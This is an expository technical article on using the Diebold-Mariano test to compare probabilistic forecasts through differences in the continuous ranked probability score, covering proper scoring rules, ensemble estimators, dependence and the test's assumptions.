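# The Diebold-Mariano test applied to differences in the continuous ranked probability score

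## The question the test answers

The Diebold-Mariano test compares two forecasting methods on the same series of outcomes. The user chooses a loss, a numerical score of each forecast against what happened, and tests whether the gap between the two methods' average losses is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano first circulated the test in 1991, for forecasts that were single numbers. Many forecasters now issue whole probability distributions, and a common loss for these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a distribution against the one value that occurred. The test needs little change for this loss. The user computes the CRPS of both methods for every outcome, subtracts one from the other, and tests whether the differences average zero.

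*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) introduces the problem with two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Suppose that over some sample period the survey forecasts have a mean squared error of 1.80 and the bond-based forecasts have one of 1.92. This difference alone does not show that surveys forecast inflation better than bond markets do, because two methods with the same expected squared error would almost never tie in a finite sample. The method with the lower error may be "truly superior or merely lucky".

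The mean difference of 0.12 is not enough to show whether the survey's lead was luck. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if the survey beat the bonds by about that much in nearly every period, but the same 0.12 would be weak evidence if the whole lead came from two or three periods in which the bond market forecast badly. The test statistic is therefore the mean difference divided by an estimate of its standard error. The test doesn't require knowing how either forecast was produced, which is useful here because a survey and a market price have no common model behind them.

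### Forecast distributions and proper scoring rules

A forecast distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome, usually as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(z) is the probability that the outcome will be z or lower. If F(2) = 0.4 and F(3) = 0.9 for next year's inflation rate, the forecast gives a 40% chance of inflation at or below 2% and a 50% chance of inflation between 2% and 3%. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases where a single number is not enough, including planning hospital capacity, balancing electricity supply and demand, and assessing flood risk.

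Scoring such a forecast is harder than scoring a point forecast, because the forecast is a curve and the outcome is one number, so there is no single error to square. The true distribution behind the outcome is never observed either. Counting how often outcomes land inside the forecaster's intervals is not enough, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) show with a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In each of 10,000 rounds they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution. Another ignored μ and issued a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the distribution of outcomes over many rounds. Their 90% intervals contained the outcome almost equally often, 90.0% of the time for the first forecaster and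 90.7% for the second, but the first forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29 and the second's 4.65. A single score therefore has to reflect both calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, and sharpness, the narrowness of the forecast distributions.

A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a penalty to the forecast distribution F when the value y occurs. Let H be the distribution that the forecaster really believes in. The rule is proper if, for all F and H,

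$$E_H\,S(H,Y) \le E_H\,S(F,Y),$$

where the outcome Y follows H. In words, no forecaster can lower the expected penalty by issuing something other than an honest opinion. The rule is strictly proper if every dishonest forecast makes the expected penalty strictly worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first work on the problem, in 1950, and McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general concept, in 1956.

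Some reasonable-looking penalties reward forecasters for announcing probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% and must announce a probability p. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. If the penalty is |p − y|, its expected value is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by announcing certain rain. Brier's rule squares the gap, so the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21, compared with 0.30 at p = 1. Under an improper score such as |p − y|, the method with the lower expected loss may be the worse forecaster, so a significant test result could point to the wrong method.

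Two limits of propriety affect what a comparison of scores means. First, propriety concerns the average over all cases. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a forecaster with the best available information and an "extremist" whose forecasts were always 2.5 units higher. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean absolute errors of their point forecasts were 0.64 and 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. Lerch and colleagues show that the same reversal can happen with forecast distributions, so a proper score no longer guarantees that the ideal forecast scores best on average when cases are selected after seeing the outcomes. Second, proper scores agree only about the ideal forecast. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited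 data. A finding that two methods are equally accurate, or that one is better, therefore holds only for the score used.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS is a strictly proper scoring rule for outcomes on a numerical scale, provided that the forecast distributions have finite means. Its definition is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

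The term 1{y ≤ z} is a step function that equals 0 for z below the outcome y and 1 from y upwards. It is the distribution that a forecaster with perfect foresight would have issued. At each threshold z, the squared difference between the forecast distribution F and this step function is the Brier score for the forecast probability that the outcome will not exceed z. The CRPS integrates these scores over all z. A lower CRPS is better, and zero means that the forecaster put all the probability on the value that occurred.

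A second form gives the same number:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,E|X-X'| ,$$

where X and X′ are independent random draws from F. The first part is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, and it rewards forecasts that put their probability close to what happened. The second part gives back half of the forecast's own spread, the average distance between two of its draws. Without it, a forecaster would do best to put everything on the median, much as the rain forecaster did best to announce certain rain.

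A simple example shows the trade-off between the two parts. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) gives the CRPS formula for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly between a and b, when the outcome y falls inside that range: ((y − a)² + (b − y)²) / (2(b − a)) − (b − a)/6. Suppose three forecasters predict inflation. The first spreads the probability evenly between 1% and 4%, the second spreads it evenly between 1.5% and 2.5%, and the third predicts exactly 2%. Inflation then turns out to be either 2% or 4%.

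| Forecast | CRPS if inflation is 2% | CRPS if inflation is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Even between 1% and 4% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Even between 1.5% and 2.5% | 0.08 | 1.83 |
| Exactly 2% | 0.00 | 2.00 |

For the first forecast and an outcome of 2%, the average distance from a draw to the outcome is 0.83, and subtracting half the spread, 0.50, gives a CRPS of 0.33. The narrow forecast scores better when it is right and much worse when it is wrong. A point forecast has zero spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error. The CRPS is also in the units of the outcome, here percentage points, so a full distribution and a point forecast can be compared on one scale. There is also a closed formula for the CRPS of a normal forecast distribution.

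The factor of one half lets the score assess calibration and sharpness together. If outcomes follow F, the first part averages out to the spread of F, and subtracting half the spread leaves the other half as the expected score. Among forecasters whose distributions are all correct given what each of them knows, the one with the narrowest distributions therefore has the lowest mean score. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the forecaster who knew μ had a mean CRPS of 0.56 and the one who ignored it had 0.78, although their interval coverage was nearly the same.

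If the outcome follows the distribution H and the forecaster issues F, the expected CRPS exceeds its lowest attainable value by the integral of (F(z) − H(z))² over z. Two methods therefore have the same expected CRPS when their distributions are, on average, equally far from the truth by this measure, even if they don't resemble each other. For example, a method that always places a correctly shaped distribution half a point too high has the same expected CRPS as one that always places it half a point too low, although the difference would matter a good deal to a central bank.

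The usual citation for the CRPS is a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler, but in slides for a 2004 workshop, Gneiting called the score's origins unclear and also listed two later candidates. Waghmare and Ziegel say the CRPS is now the most popular score for real-valued quantities in meteorology.

### What the test needs to contend with

F_t and G_t are the two methods' forecast distributions of the outcome y_t in each of n forecast cases. The score differential d_t is the CRPS of F_t minus the CRPS of G_t for the same outcome, so negative values favour F. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is equal predictive accuracy, meaning that d_t has expected value zero. In Diebold's example, which uses squared error instead of the CRPS, the null hypothesis is that the survey and the bond market have the same expected squared error, even though the figures 1.80 and 1.92 differ.

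The horizon k is the number of time steps between issuing a forecast and the outcome. For example, Gneiting and colleagues evaluated two-hour-ahead forecasts of hourly average wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, so k = 2.

When forecasts look more than one step ahead, their errors can be serially correlated, which means that errors close together in time tend to resemble each other. Suppose one wind forecast is issued at 1 pm for 3 pm and the next at 2 pm for 4 pm. If the wind picks up unexpectedly at 2:30 pm, both forecasts miss it, and their errors will probably have the same sign. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, note that the errors of optimal k-step-ahead forecasts can be correlated over at most k − 1 steps, so in this example only adjacent errors can be correlated. The errors of suboptimal forecasts can stay correlated for longer. If the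 loss differentials also move together, a hundred of them carry less information than a hundred independent ones, and a standard error that ignores this will usually be too small. The differentials are not always correlated, though, because both methods miss the same gust and subtracting one loss from the other may cancel the shared part. Diebold and Lopez regard this as something to check in the data.

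A test's size is how often it rejects when the two methods are equally accurate. In 1,000 artificial series where this is true, a test at the 5% level should reject about 50 times. If it rejects 120 times, its size is 12%, so it falsely rejects more than twice as often as it should. A test's power is how often it rejects when the methods do differ in accuracy. If it rejects in 600 of 1,000 such series, its power is 60%.

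A test can keep its size correct by giving up power. For two-hour-ahead forecasts, keeping only every second case removes the overlap between neighbours. Diebold and Lopez describe this approach for simple tests based on signs and ranks. It keeps the size exact if the dependence stops after k − 1 steps, but it discards half of the observations when k = 2, which reduces power. The Diebold-Mariano test keeps all the cases and accounts for the serial correlation in the standard error, which requires estimating that correlation.

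### From a 1991 discussion paper to the CRPS

Diebold wrote *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* with Mariano in the summer of 1991, while visiting the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which published it as a discussion paper that September. They built on earlier tests by Granger and Newbold and by Meese and Rogoff. According to Diebold and Mariano (1991), their test was new in letting the user choose the loss, which need not be quadratic or even symmetric. The forecast errors could also be non-normal, biased, serially correlated, and correlated between the two methods.

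*Econometrica* rejected Diebold and Mariano's *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* after a long delay. By Diebold's account, the referee wrote a quarter-page report and was bewildered that anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* published the paper in 1995, and a year later *Econometrica* printed an extension of the test. In 2002 the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* reprinted the original as one of the ten most influential papers of the journal's first twenty years. EconPapers listed 5,455 citations of the paper in June 2026.

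The original paper was about errors of point forecasts, but its argument applies equally to scores for distributions, because its central assumption concerns only the series of loss differences, which must have a stable mean, variance and autocovariances. In a September 2026 survey of probabilistic forecasting, Besher and colleagues apply the test directly to differences in proper scores such as the CRPS and call it "the standard approach for pairwise comparison". *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) defines the test for any proper score, with the CRPS as its first example. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) uses the CRPS with the test to judge whether differences between weather forecasting methods are significant.

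## How the series of CRPS differences is formed

The test uses one number per forecast case, the score differential:

$$d_t=\mathrm{CRPS}(F_t,y_t)-\mathrm{CRPS}(G_t,y_t).$$

Negative values favour F. Swapping the two methods only reverses the signs, so a report of the result has to state which method comes first.

The two forecasts must have the same horizon as well as the same outcome. If one method issues a wind forecast every hour and another every three hours, the newest forecasts at 3 pm might be two hours old for the first method and four hours old for the second. The difference in CRPS would then partly reflect the first method's two hours of newer information rather than the quality of the methods.

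The mean of the differentials equals the difference between the two mean scores, but the test needs the individual d_t for its standard error, because subtracting case by case removes much of the variation that the two scores share.

The differences have to stay in time order, because the standard error depends on the correlation between d_t and its earlier values. If Wednesday's outcome is missing and the user deletes the row, the calculation treats Tuesday and Thursday as one day apart instead of two. Keeping Wednesday in the series as a missing value avoids this error. A case for which only one method issued a forecast has to be dropped for both methods. If a method tends to issue no forecast in difficult weather, the remaining cases are easier than the full set, and no later step of the test can correct for that.

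Each forecast horizon has its own series of CRPS differences. Jordan's *Facets of Forecast Evaluation* (2016) compares the Bank of England's inflation forecasts with those of a simple model that predicts inflation from its own previous value. Each of the four horizons has 45 quarterly differences, covering a different period. The one-quarter-ahead series runs from the first quarter of 1993 to the first quarter of 2004, and the four-quarter-ahead series starts and ends three quarters later.

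### Two normal forecasts with the same mean

For a standard normal forecast, the average distance from a draw to the outcome y is y(2Φ(y) − 1) + 2φ(y), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. Half the average distance between two draws is 1/√π, about 0.564. The CRPS is the first quantity minus the second. Two rules that Jordan lists extend this to every normal forecast: adding a constant to both forecast and outcome leaves the CRPS unchanged, and multiplying both by σ multiplies the CRPS by σ. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, therefore,

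$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left\{z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right\},\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Let F be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let G be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

| Outcome y | CRPS of F | CRPS of G | d_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 | 0.467 | −0.234 |
| 1 | 0.602 | 0.663 | −0.060 |
| 3 | 2.437 | 1.989 | +0.448 |
| 10 | 9.436 | 8.872 | +0.564 |

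Both forecasts have mean 0, so the squared error of the mean is y² for both. Every squared-error differential is therefore zero, and a Diebold-Mariano test on squared errors could not distinguish the forecasts. The CRPS differential is negative when the outcome lies within about 1.2 of the mean and positive when it lies further out.

The sign of one d_t is weak evidence about which forecast is better. The expected value of d_t is −0.092 if the outcomes follow F and +0.092 if they follow G. Even when they follow F, G scores better in about 23% of cases.

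The differentials should be averaged, because counting wins can favor one of two equally accurate forecasts. Suppose the outcomes are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.46, so that forecast F is too narrow and forecast G too wide. The two forecasts then have the same expected CRPS, so the null hypothesis of equal predictive accuracy is true. F nevertheless has the lower score in about 59% of cases, because its wins are more frequent but smaller than its losses. Jordan calls the mean difference the only valid measure for comparing two forecasts, because propriety concerns expected scores.

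### How large a single differential can be

In the table, d_t levels off at 0.564 as the outcome moves away, although both scores keep growing. This happens because the CRPS grows in step with the distance to a remote outcome, whatever the forecast, and the subtraction cancels the growth. To see it in general, write the differential as one integral and factor the difference of the two squares:

$$d_t=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F_t(z)-G_t(z)\bigr)\bigl(F_t(z)+G_t(z)-2\cdot\mathbf 1\{y_t\le z\}\bigr)\,dz .$$

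Both distribution functions lie between 0 and 1, and the step function is either 0 or 1, so the second factor always lies between −2 and 2. Therefore

$$|d_t|\le 2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|F_t(z)-G_t(z)|\,dz .$$

The right-hand side depends only on how far apart the two forecasts are, not on the outcome, and it is finite whenever both forecasts have finite means. For the two normal forecasts above, the integral is 0.798 and the bound is 1.596, nearly three times the largest value that d_t approaches. The differential can come much closer to the bound for other forecasts. If F puts all its probability on 0, and G puts 99% on 0 and 1% on 100, the integral is 1, the bound is 2, and any outcome above 100 gives a differential of 1.99.

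Squared-error differences have no such limit. For point forecasts a and b, the difference (y − a)² − (y − b)² equals (b − a)(2y − a − b), which is unbounded in y unless a = b. For two normal forecasts with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 0.5, an outcome of 3 gives a squared-error difference of 2.75 and a CRPS difference of 0.497, while an outcome of 20 gives 19.75 and 0.500. One extreme outcome can therefore dominate a squared-error comparison of two nearly identical forecasts, but not a CRPS comparison.

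The bound holds for each case and is wide when the forecasts disagree strongly. Disagreement tends to grow in volatile periods. Suppose F always issues the correct normal distribution and G issues the same distribution with twice the standard deviation. By the scaling rule, the expected differential is −0.092 when the correct standard deviation is 1 and −0.92 when it is 10. If the correct standard deviation is 10 in one case in ten and 1 in the rest, the cases with the larger value contribute just over half of the mean differential.

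In Jordan's inflation series, the simple model was fitted to only the latest six quarters, which at the start of 1993 included unusually high inflation. The model overpredicted by a wide margin, while the Bank of England did not, so the first CRPS differentials were far from the rest. The excess kurtosis of the differentials, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a normal distribution, was between 5.4 and 8.5 at the four horizons. With 45 quarters in each series, a few early forecasts strongly affect the mean differential.

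### Forecasts issued as samples

Many forecast distributions have no formula. Weather centres, for example, run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and issue the resulting values, called an ensemble. Let x_1, …, x_M be the M members. The usual estimate of the CRPS replaces both averages in its second form with averages over the members:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CRPS}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i-x_j| .$$

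This formula gives the exact CRPS of the step function that assigns each member probability 1/M. As an estimate of the CRPS of the distribution the members were drawn from, it is too high on average. Of the M² pairs in the double sum, M pair a member with itself and contribute zero, so the sum understates the spread and the formula subtracts too little. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, showed that the average excess is E|X₁ − X₂|/(2M), where X₁ and X₂ are two different members, so it doesn't depend on the outcomes.

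For a correct standard normal forecast, the estimate from M ensemble members averages 0.564(1 + 1/M), which is 0.621 with 10 members and 0.575 with 50. If F is the 10-member ensemble and G the 50-member one, the expected differential is +0.045, although both sample the same correct distribution. This spurious gap is about half as large as the real penalty of 0.092 for doubling the forecast's standard deviation. Adding forecast cases does not remove the gap and makes the test more likely to reject.

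The remedy is to divide by the number of genuine pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CRPS}}_{\text{fair}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j\ne i}|x_i-x_j| .$$

With independent members, this averages 0.564 in the example for every M of 2 or more, and the gap of 0.045 disappears. Ferro and colleagues also give a correction that adjusts the score to any other ensemble size, so a user can estimate what a 10-member system would have scored with 50 members.

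Even when two ensembles are the same size, the usual estimate gives an advantage to the overconfident one if they are small. In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro calculated which ensemble spread gives the best expected score when outcomes are standard normal. The best standard deviation should be 1, but under the usual estimate it is 0.38 for 2 members, 0.63 for 4, 0.79 for 8 and 0.96 for 50. Under the corrected estimate it is 1 at every size, which is why Ferro calls that estimate fair.

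The corrected estimate is zero whenever all members but one equal the outcome exactly, however wrong the last member is. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring rules* (2026) describes this problem and an "almost fair" score that avoids it by taking a weighted average of the corrected and uncorrected estimates.

A more serious limit is that the correction assumes independent members. Roberts (2026) examined weather forecasting methods that adjust each member using the ensemble mean, which makes the members depend on one another. By Roberts's formulas, if ten members are correct to begin with and the predictable part of the outcome varies much more than the noise, stretching the members away from their mean by 24% lowers the expected corrected score from 0.564 to 0.558. The score improves even though the stretched ensemble is too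 wide. Ferro had already shown that no single score is fair for every kind of dependence.

Forecasters have therefore not settled on one estimate of the CRPS. *GenCast* (2023), on a machine-learned weather model, uses the uncorrected estimate because its forecasts start from a fixed set of existing analyses, so the number of distinct members can't be increased at will. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) does the same for an ensemble whose members are not independent draws, and adds that the uncorrected score better reflects the forecasts users would receive. That reason is sound for choosing which product to use, but comparing the underlying forecasting systems calls for the corrected score, if the correction's assumption holds.

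*WeatherNext 3* describes the difference between the CRPS estimates as small for around 50 members. It is about 2% of the score of a correct forecast, which matters when one forecast's CRPS is computed from a formula and the other's from an ensemble, because the Diebold-Mariano test can find even smaller differences significant. In *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, a difference of 1.1% was significant, with mean CRPS values of 0.861 and 0.871.

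Reducing the larger ensemble to the size of the smaller one removes the advantage of size only if the members kept are chosen at random. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares 10-member ensembles with 200-member ones whose members don't meet the assumptions of the corrected score. It replaces the 200 members with 10 of their quantiles, evenly spaced in probability. Ten such quantiles represent a distribution far better than ten random draws. For a correct standard normal forecast, their average CRPS is about 0.57, against 0.62 for ten random members, so the larger ensemble keeps nearly all of its advantage.

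### Many stations, hours or horizons

Forecasters often score many outcomes at each time, such as the temperature at 100 stations or the electricity price in each hour of the next day. Pooling all these differentials into one long series and treating them as independent overstates the evidence, because one weather system affects many stations at once. If a day's differentials at 30 stations have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their mean is 15.5 times as large as it would be under independence. A standard error that assumes independence is then about a quarter of the correct size.

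One solution is to average over the stations first. In *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation*, Lakatos averages each method's CRPS over a group of stations for each day and then takes the difference between the two methods. The temperature forecasts for the 30 stations left out of training cover 305 days, so the test has n = 305 daily differentials rather than 30 × 305 = 9,150. Each day's average must cover the same stations for both methods. The CRPS is computed at each station before averaging, because averaging the temperatures first would test forecasts of the regional mean instead.

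Forecasters of day-ahead electricity prices predict all 24 hours of the next day at once, from the same information, so the errors within a day are closely related. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) recommends either 24 separate tests, one for each hour, or a single test on daily differentials. *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (2018) introduced the daily version, which sums each method's absolute errors over the 24 hours before subtracting one total from the other. The paper's test period of 1,459 days gives 1,459 differentials from about 35,000 hourly prices.

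The hourly and daily versions of the test both carry over to the CRPS. *Comparing the Forecasting Performances of Linear Models for Electricity Prices* (2018) tests CRPS differences separately for each hour. *Ensemble Forecasting for Intraday Electricity Prices* (2020) averages the CRPS along each simulated price path, adds up the results for the day and tests the daily differences. A third option is to keep the full hourly series and account for the dependence in the standard error. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices in Europe* (2017) does this for absolute errors, allowing for correlation at lags of up to 23 hours, and also tests each hour separately. This option requires a stronger assumption, that the hourly differences have the same mean and variance at 4 am as at the evening peak.

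*A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) points out that separate tests for each hour show where a method is better, while a joint test gives one p-value for the whole comparison. But if two methods are equally accurate in every hour, 24 tests at the 5% level produce 1.2 false rejections on average. A user who runs them all and reports the best hour will often find a statistically significant difference when none exists.

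With averaging, the null hypothesis of the joint test is that the methods are equally accurate on average over the day, so the test can miss a method that is much better at night and worse by the same amount in the afternoon. Hours with large price swings also count for more, because the CRPS is in the units of the outcome. Relative accuracy also varied across Lakatos's stations. A neural network that passes information between neighbouring stations did much worse than a simpler network on the Feldberg, a mountain station at 1,490 metres. At Erfurt-Weimar, which has two training stations within 50 kilometres, its mean absolute error was 17% lower than the simpler network's. A regional average is appropriate for a weather service choosing a single model for the region, but not for someone who needs a forecast for the Feldberg.

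The same choice exists for forecast horizons. A user who wants a single result for forecasts one to seven days ahead can average each method's seven CRPS values for the forecasts issued on the same day, then subtract one average from the other. Consecutive differences then share most of their outcomes, and seven-day forecasts issued up to six days apart cover overlapping periods. The standard error therefore has to allow for correlation over at least six days, even though the one-day forecasts alone might need no such allowance.

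## Theory: the test statistic and its assumptions

The test starts from the mean of the n score differentials,

$$\bar d=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}d_t .$$

When the two methods are equally accurate, this mean can still differ from zero by chance. How large a difference is plausible depends on the variance of the mean, which depends on the correlation between differentials.

### From the mean differential to the test statistic

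Write γ_j for the autocovariance at lag j, the covariance between d_t and d_{t−j}, so that γ_0 is the variance of a single differential. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms. With three cases, d_1 + d_2 + d_3 has variance 3γ_0 + 4γ_1 + 2γ_2, because two pairs of cases lie one step apart, one pair lies two steps apart, and each pair counts twice. Dividing by 3² gives the variance of the mean. For n cases the same count gives

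$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac1n\Bigl[\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\Bigl(1-\frac jn\Bigr)\gamma_j\Bigr].$$

If the autocovariances die out within a few steps and n is large, the factors 1 − j/n are close to 1 wherever γ_j is not negligible. The bracket is then close to the long-run variance,

$$\omega^2=\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma_j .$$

The central limit theorem supplies the shape of the distribution. Its familiar version says that the mean of many independent values is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of each value. A version for dependent series holds if cases far apart in time are nearly independent. One way to prove it is to cut the series into long blocks with short gaps between them. The block sums are almost independent, so the familiar theorem applies to them, and the gaps hold too few cases to affect the mean. With μ for the expected value of d_t, the result is

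$$\sqrt n\,(\bar d-\mu)\;\to\;N(0,\omega^2).$$

The differentials don't need to be normal, so the heavy tails in Jordan's inflation series don't invalidate the theorem. With only 45 quarters, though, the heavy tails can make the normal approximation poor.

In practice ω² is unknown, and the user estimates it, usually from the sample autocovariances up to a truncation lag m. If the estimate approaches the true value as n grows, replacing ω² by the estimate leaves the limit unchanged. Under the null hypothesis μ = 0, so the test statistic is

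$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}\;\to\;N(0,1).$$

*Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) uses this statistic with the CRPS and two other scores. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) calls the test "a carefully adapted Student's t-test", and the adaptation is the long-run variance. If the differentials are uncorrelated, ω² equals γ_0 and DM is the ordinary t-statistic for a mean of zero. DM has no units. For example, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies its numerator and denominator by 1.8 and leaves it unchanged.

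### Decision rules and the confidence interval

Suppose two methods, F and G, each issue a two-day-ahead temperature forecast every day for 400 days. The mean CRPS is 0.855 degrees for F and 0.900 for G, so the mean differential is −0.045. The sample variance of the differentials is 0.16 and their autocovariance at lag 1 is 0.045. If the autocovariances at higher lags are zero, the estimated long-run variance is 0.16 + 2 × 0.045 = 0.25. The standard error is then 0.5/√400 = 0.025, and DM = −1.8.

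| Null hypothesis | Reject at the 5% level if | p-value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| F and G are equally accurate: E(d_t) = 0 | DM is below −1.96 or above 1.96 | 0.072 |
| F is no better than G: E(d_t) ≥ 0 | DM is below −1.645 | 0.036 |
| G is no better than F: E(d_t) ≤ 0 | DM is above 1.645 | 0.964 |

Ignoring the autocovariance would have given a standard error of 0.020, a DM of −2.25 and a two-sided p-value of 0.024. The correlation at a single lag therefore changes the conclusion of the two-sided test.

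The one-sided test can reject when the two-sided test does not because it puts the whole 5% into one tail. This is legitimate if the user chose the direction before seeing the scores, for example when a weather service will replace its current method only if the new one is better. Studies of electricity markets often run both one-sided tests on each pair of models. *Estimation and simulation of the transaction arrival process in intraday electricity markets* (2019) and *Probabilistic forecasting of German electricity imbalance prices* (2022) do this with CRPS losses. The two p-values add to one. If two methods are equally accurate, one of the two tests will reject at the 5% level about 10% of the time, so testing each at 2.5% gives an error rate of about 5% for the pair.

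The matching 95% confidence interval for the expected differential is

$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{\hat\omega}{\sqrt n},$$

which runs from −0.094 to 0.004 in the example. It contains zero exactly when the two-sided test does not reject. The interval is more informative than the verdict, because it shows that the data are compatible with F being better by about 10% of G's score as well as with G being very slightly better. Failing to reject is therefore poor evidence that the methods are equally good.

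### What the null hypothesis means under the CRPS

Let H_t be the true distribution of the outcome given everything that either method could have used when it issued its forecast. At a threshold z, the outcome falls at or below z with probability H_t(z). The expected squared gap between F_t(z) and the step function is therefore

$$H_t(1-F_t)^2+(1-H_t)F_t^2=(F_t-H_t)^2+H_t(1-H_t).$$

Integrating over z splits the expected CRPS of F_t into its distance from the truth and a remainder, the integral of H_t(1 − H_t), which even a perfect forecast would incur. The remainder is the same for G_t, so it disappears on subtraction:

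$$E(d_t\mid F_t,G_t,H_t)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl\{(F_t(z)-H_t(z))^2-(G_t(z)-H_t(z))^2\bigr\}\,dz .$$

Equal predictive accuracy means that this quantity averages zero over the forecast cases, which can happen even if both methods are badly wrong.

Two methods can also have the same expected CRPS when each uses its information perfectly. Lerch and colleagues call a forecast ideal relative to an information set if it equals the true distribution given that information. Suppose the outcome is A + B plus noise, where all three are independent standard normal variables. One forecaster knows only A and issues a normal distribution with mean A and variance 2. The other knows only B and issues a normal distribution with mean B and the same variance. The two forecasts almost always differ, but both are ideal for their information and have an expected CRPS of 0.798. A forecaster who knew both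 A and B would have an expected CRPS of 0.564.

The two forecasters can tie in expected score because neither knows everything the other knows. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*, prove that under a strictly proper score, an ideal forecast based on more information has a lower expected score than one based on only part of that information, unless the extra information never changes the forecast distribution.

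If F_t always equals H_t, the expected differential can be zero only if G_t always equals H_t too. Every differential would then be zero, so the variance would be zero and DM would be undefined. The test therefore works only for a null hypothesis that two imperfect forecasts have equal expected scores, where "imperfect" includes forecasts that are ideal for incomplete information.

### Assumption DM

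The derivation needs the differentials to behave similarly throughout the sample. Diebold puts the requirement into three conditions, which he calls Assumption DM:

$$\begin{aligned}
&E(d_t)=\mu \quad\text{for all } t,\\
&\mathrm{cov}(d_t,d_{t-j})=\gamma_j \quad\text{for all } t,\\
&0<\mathrm{var}(d_t)=\gamma_0<\infty .
\end{aligned}$$

The test requires the score differentials to be covariance stationary, with a constant mean, a positive and finite variance, and autocovariances that depend only on the lag. The outcomes and the individual scores can trend, as long as the differentials do not.

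The assumption of a constant mean is often doubtful, because one method may be better in some years and worse in others. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) study this situation in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*. Finite variance is easier to satisfy under the CRPS than under squared error. For two fixed point forecasts, the squared-error differential has infinite variance whenever the outcome does. The distance between the two forecasts limits the CRPS differential, so extreme outcomes alone cannot make its variance infinite.

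Assumption DM doesn't guarantee the normal limit, contrary to what Diebold writes, because covariance stationarity doesn't ensure that dependence fades as the lag grows. Suppose a single coin toss at the start decides whether F will be better by 0.05 in every case or worse by 0.05 in every case, and each differential also contains independent noise with standard deviation 0.4. Before the toss, every d_t has expected value zero, and every pair has the same covariance, 0.0025, so all three conditions and the null hypothesis hold. But the sample mean converges to +0.05 or −0.05, not zero. DM is around ±2.5 with 400 cases and ±12.5 with 10,000, so the test eventually rejects the true null hypothesis every time.

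Something similar can happen when a forecaster estimates a model once and never updates it, because the same estimation error then affects every later forecast. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2019) gives an example with a fixed estimation sample in which the statistic diverges with probability one although the null hypothesis is true. The paper is a comment on one of the same title by Giacomini and White (2006), who had claimed a normal limit for this case.

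Dependence can also fade too slowly for the long-run variance to be finite. In a series with long memory, the autocovariances shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. If γ_j falls in proportion to j^(−0.4), for instance, the standard error of the mean falls in proportion to n^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as many cases instead of four times as many. Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, show that long memory in the forecasts and the outcomes can carry over to the loss differentials. They extend the test to allow for this and apply it to volatility forecasts.

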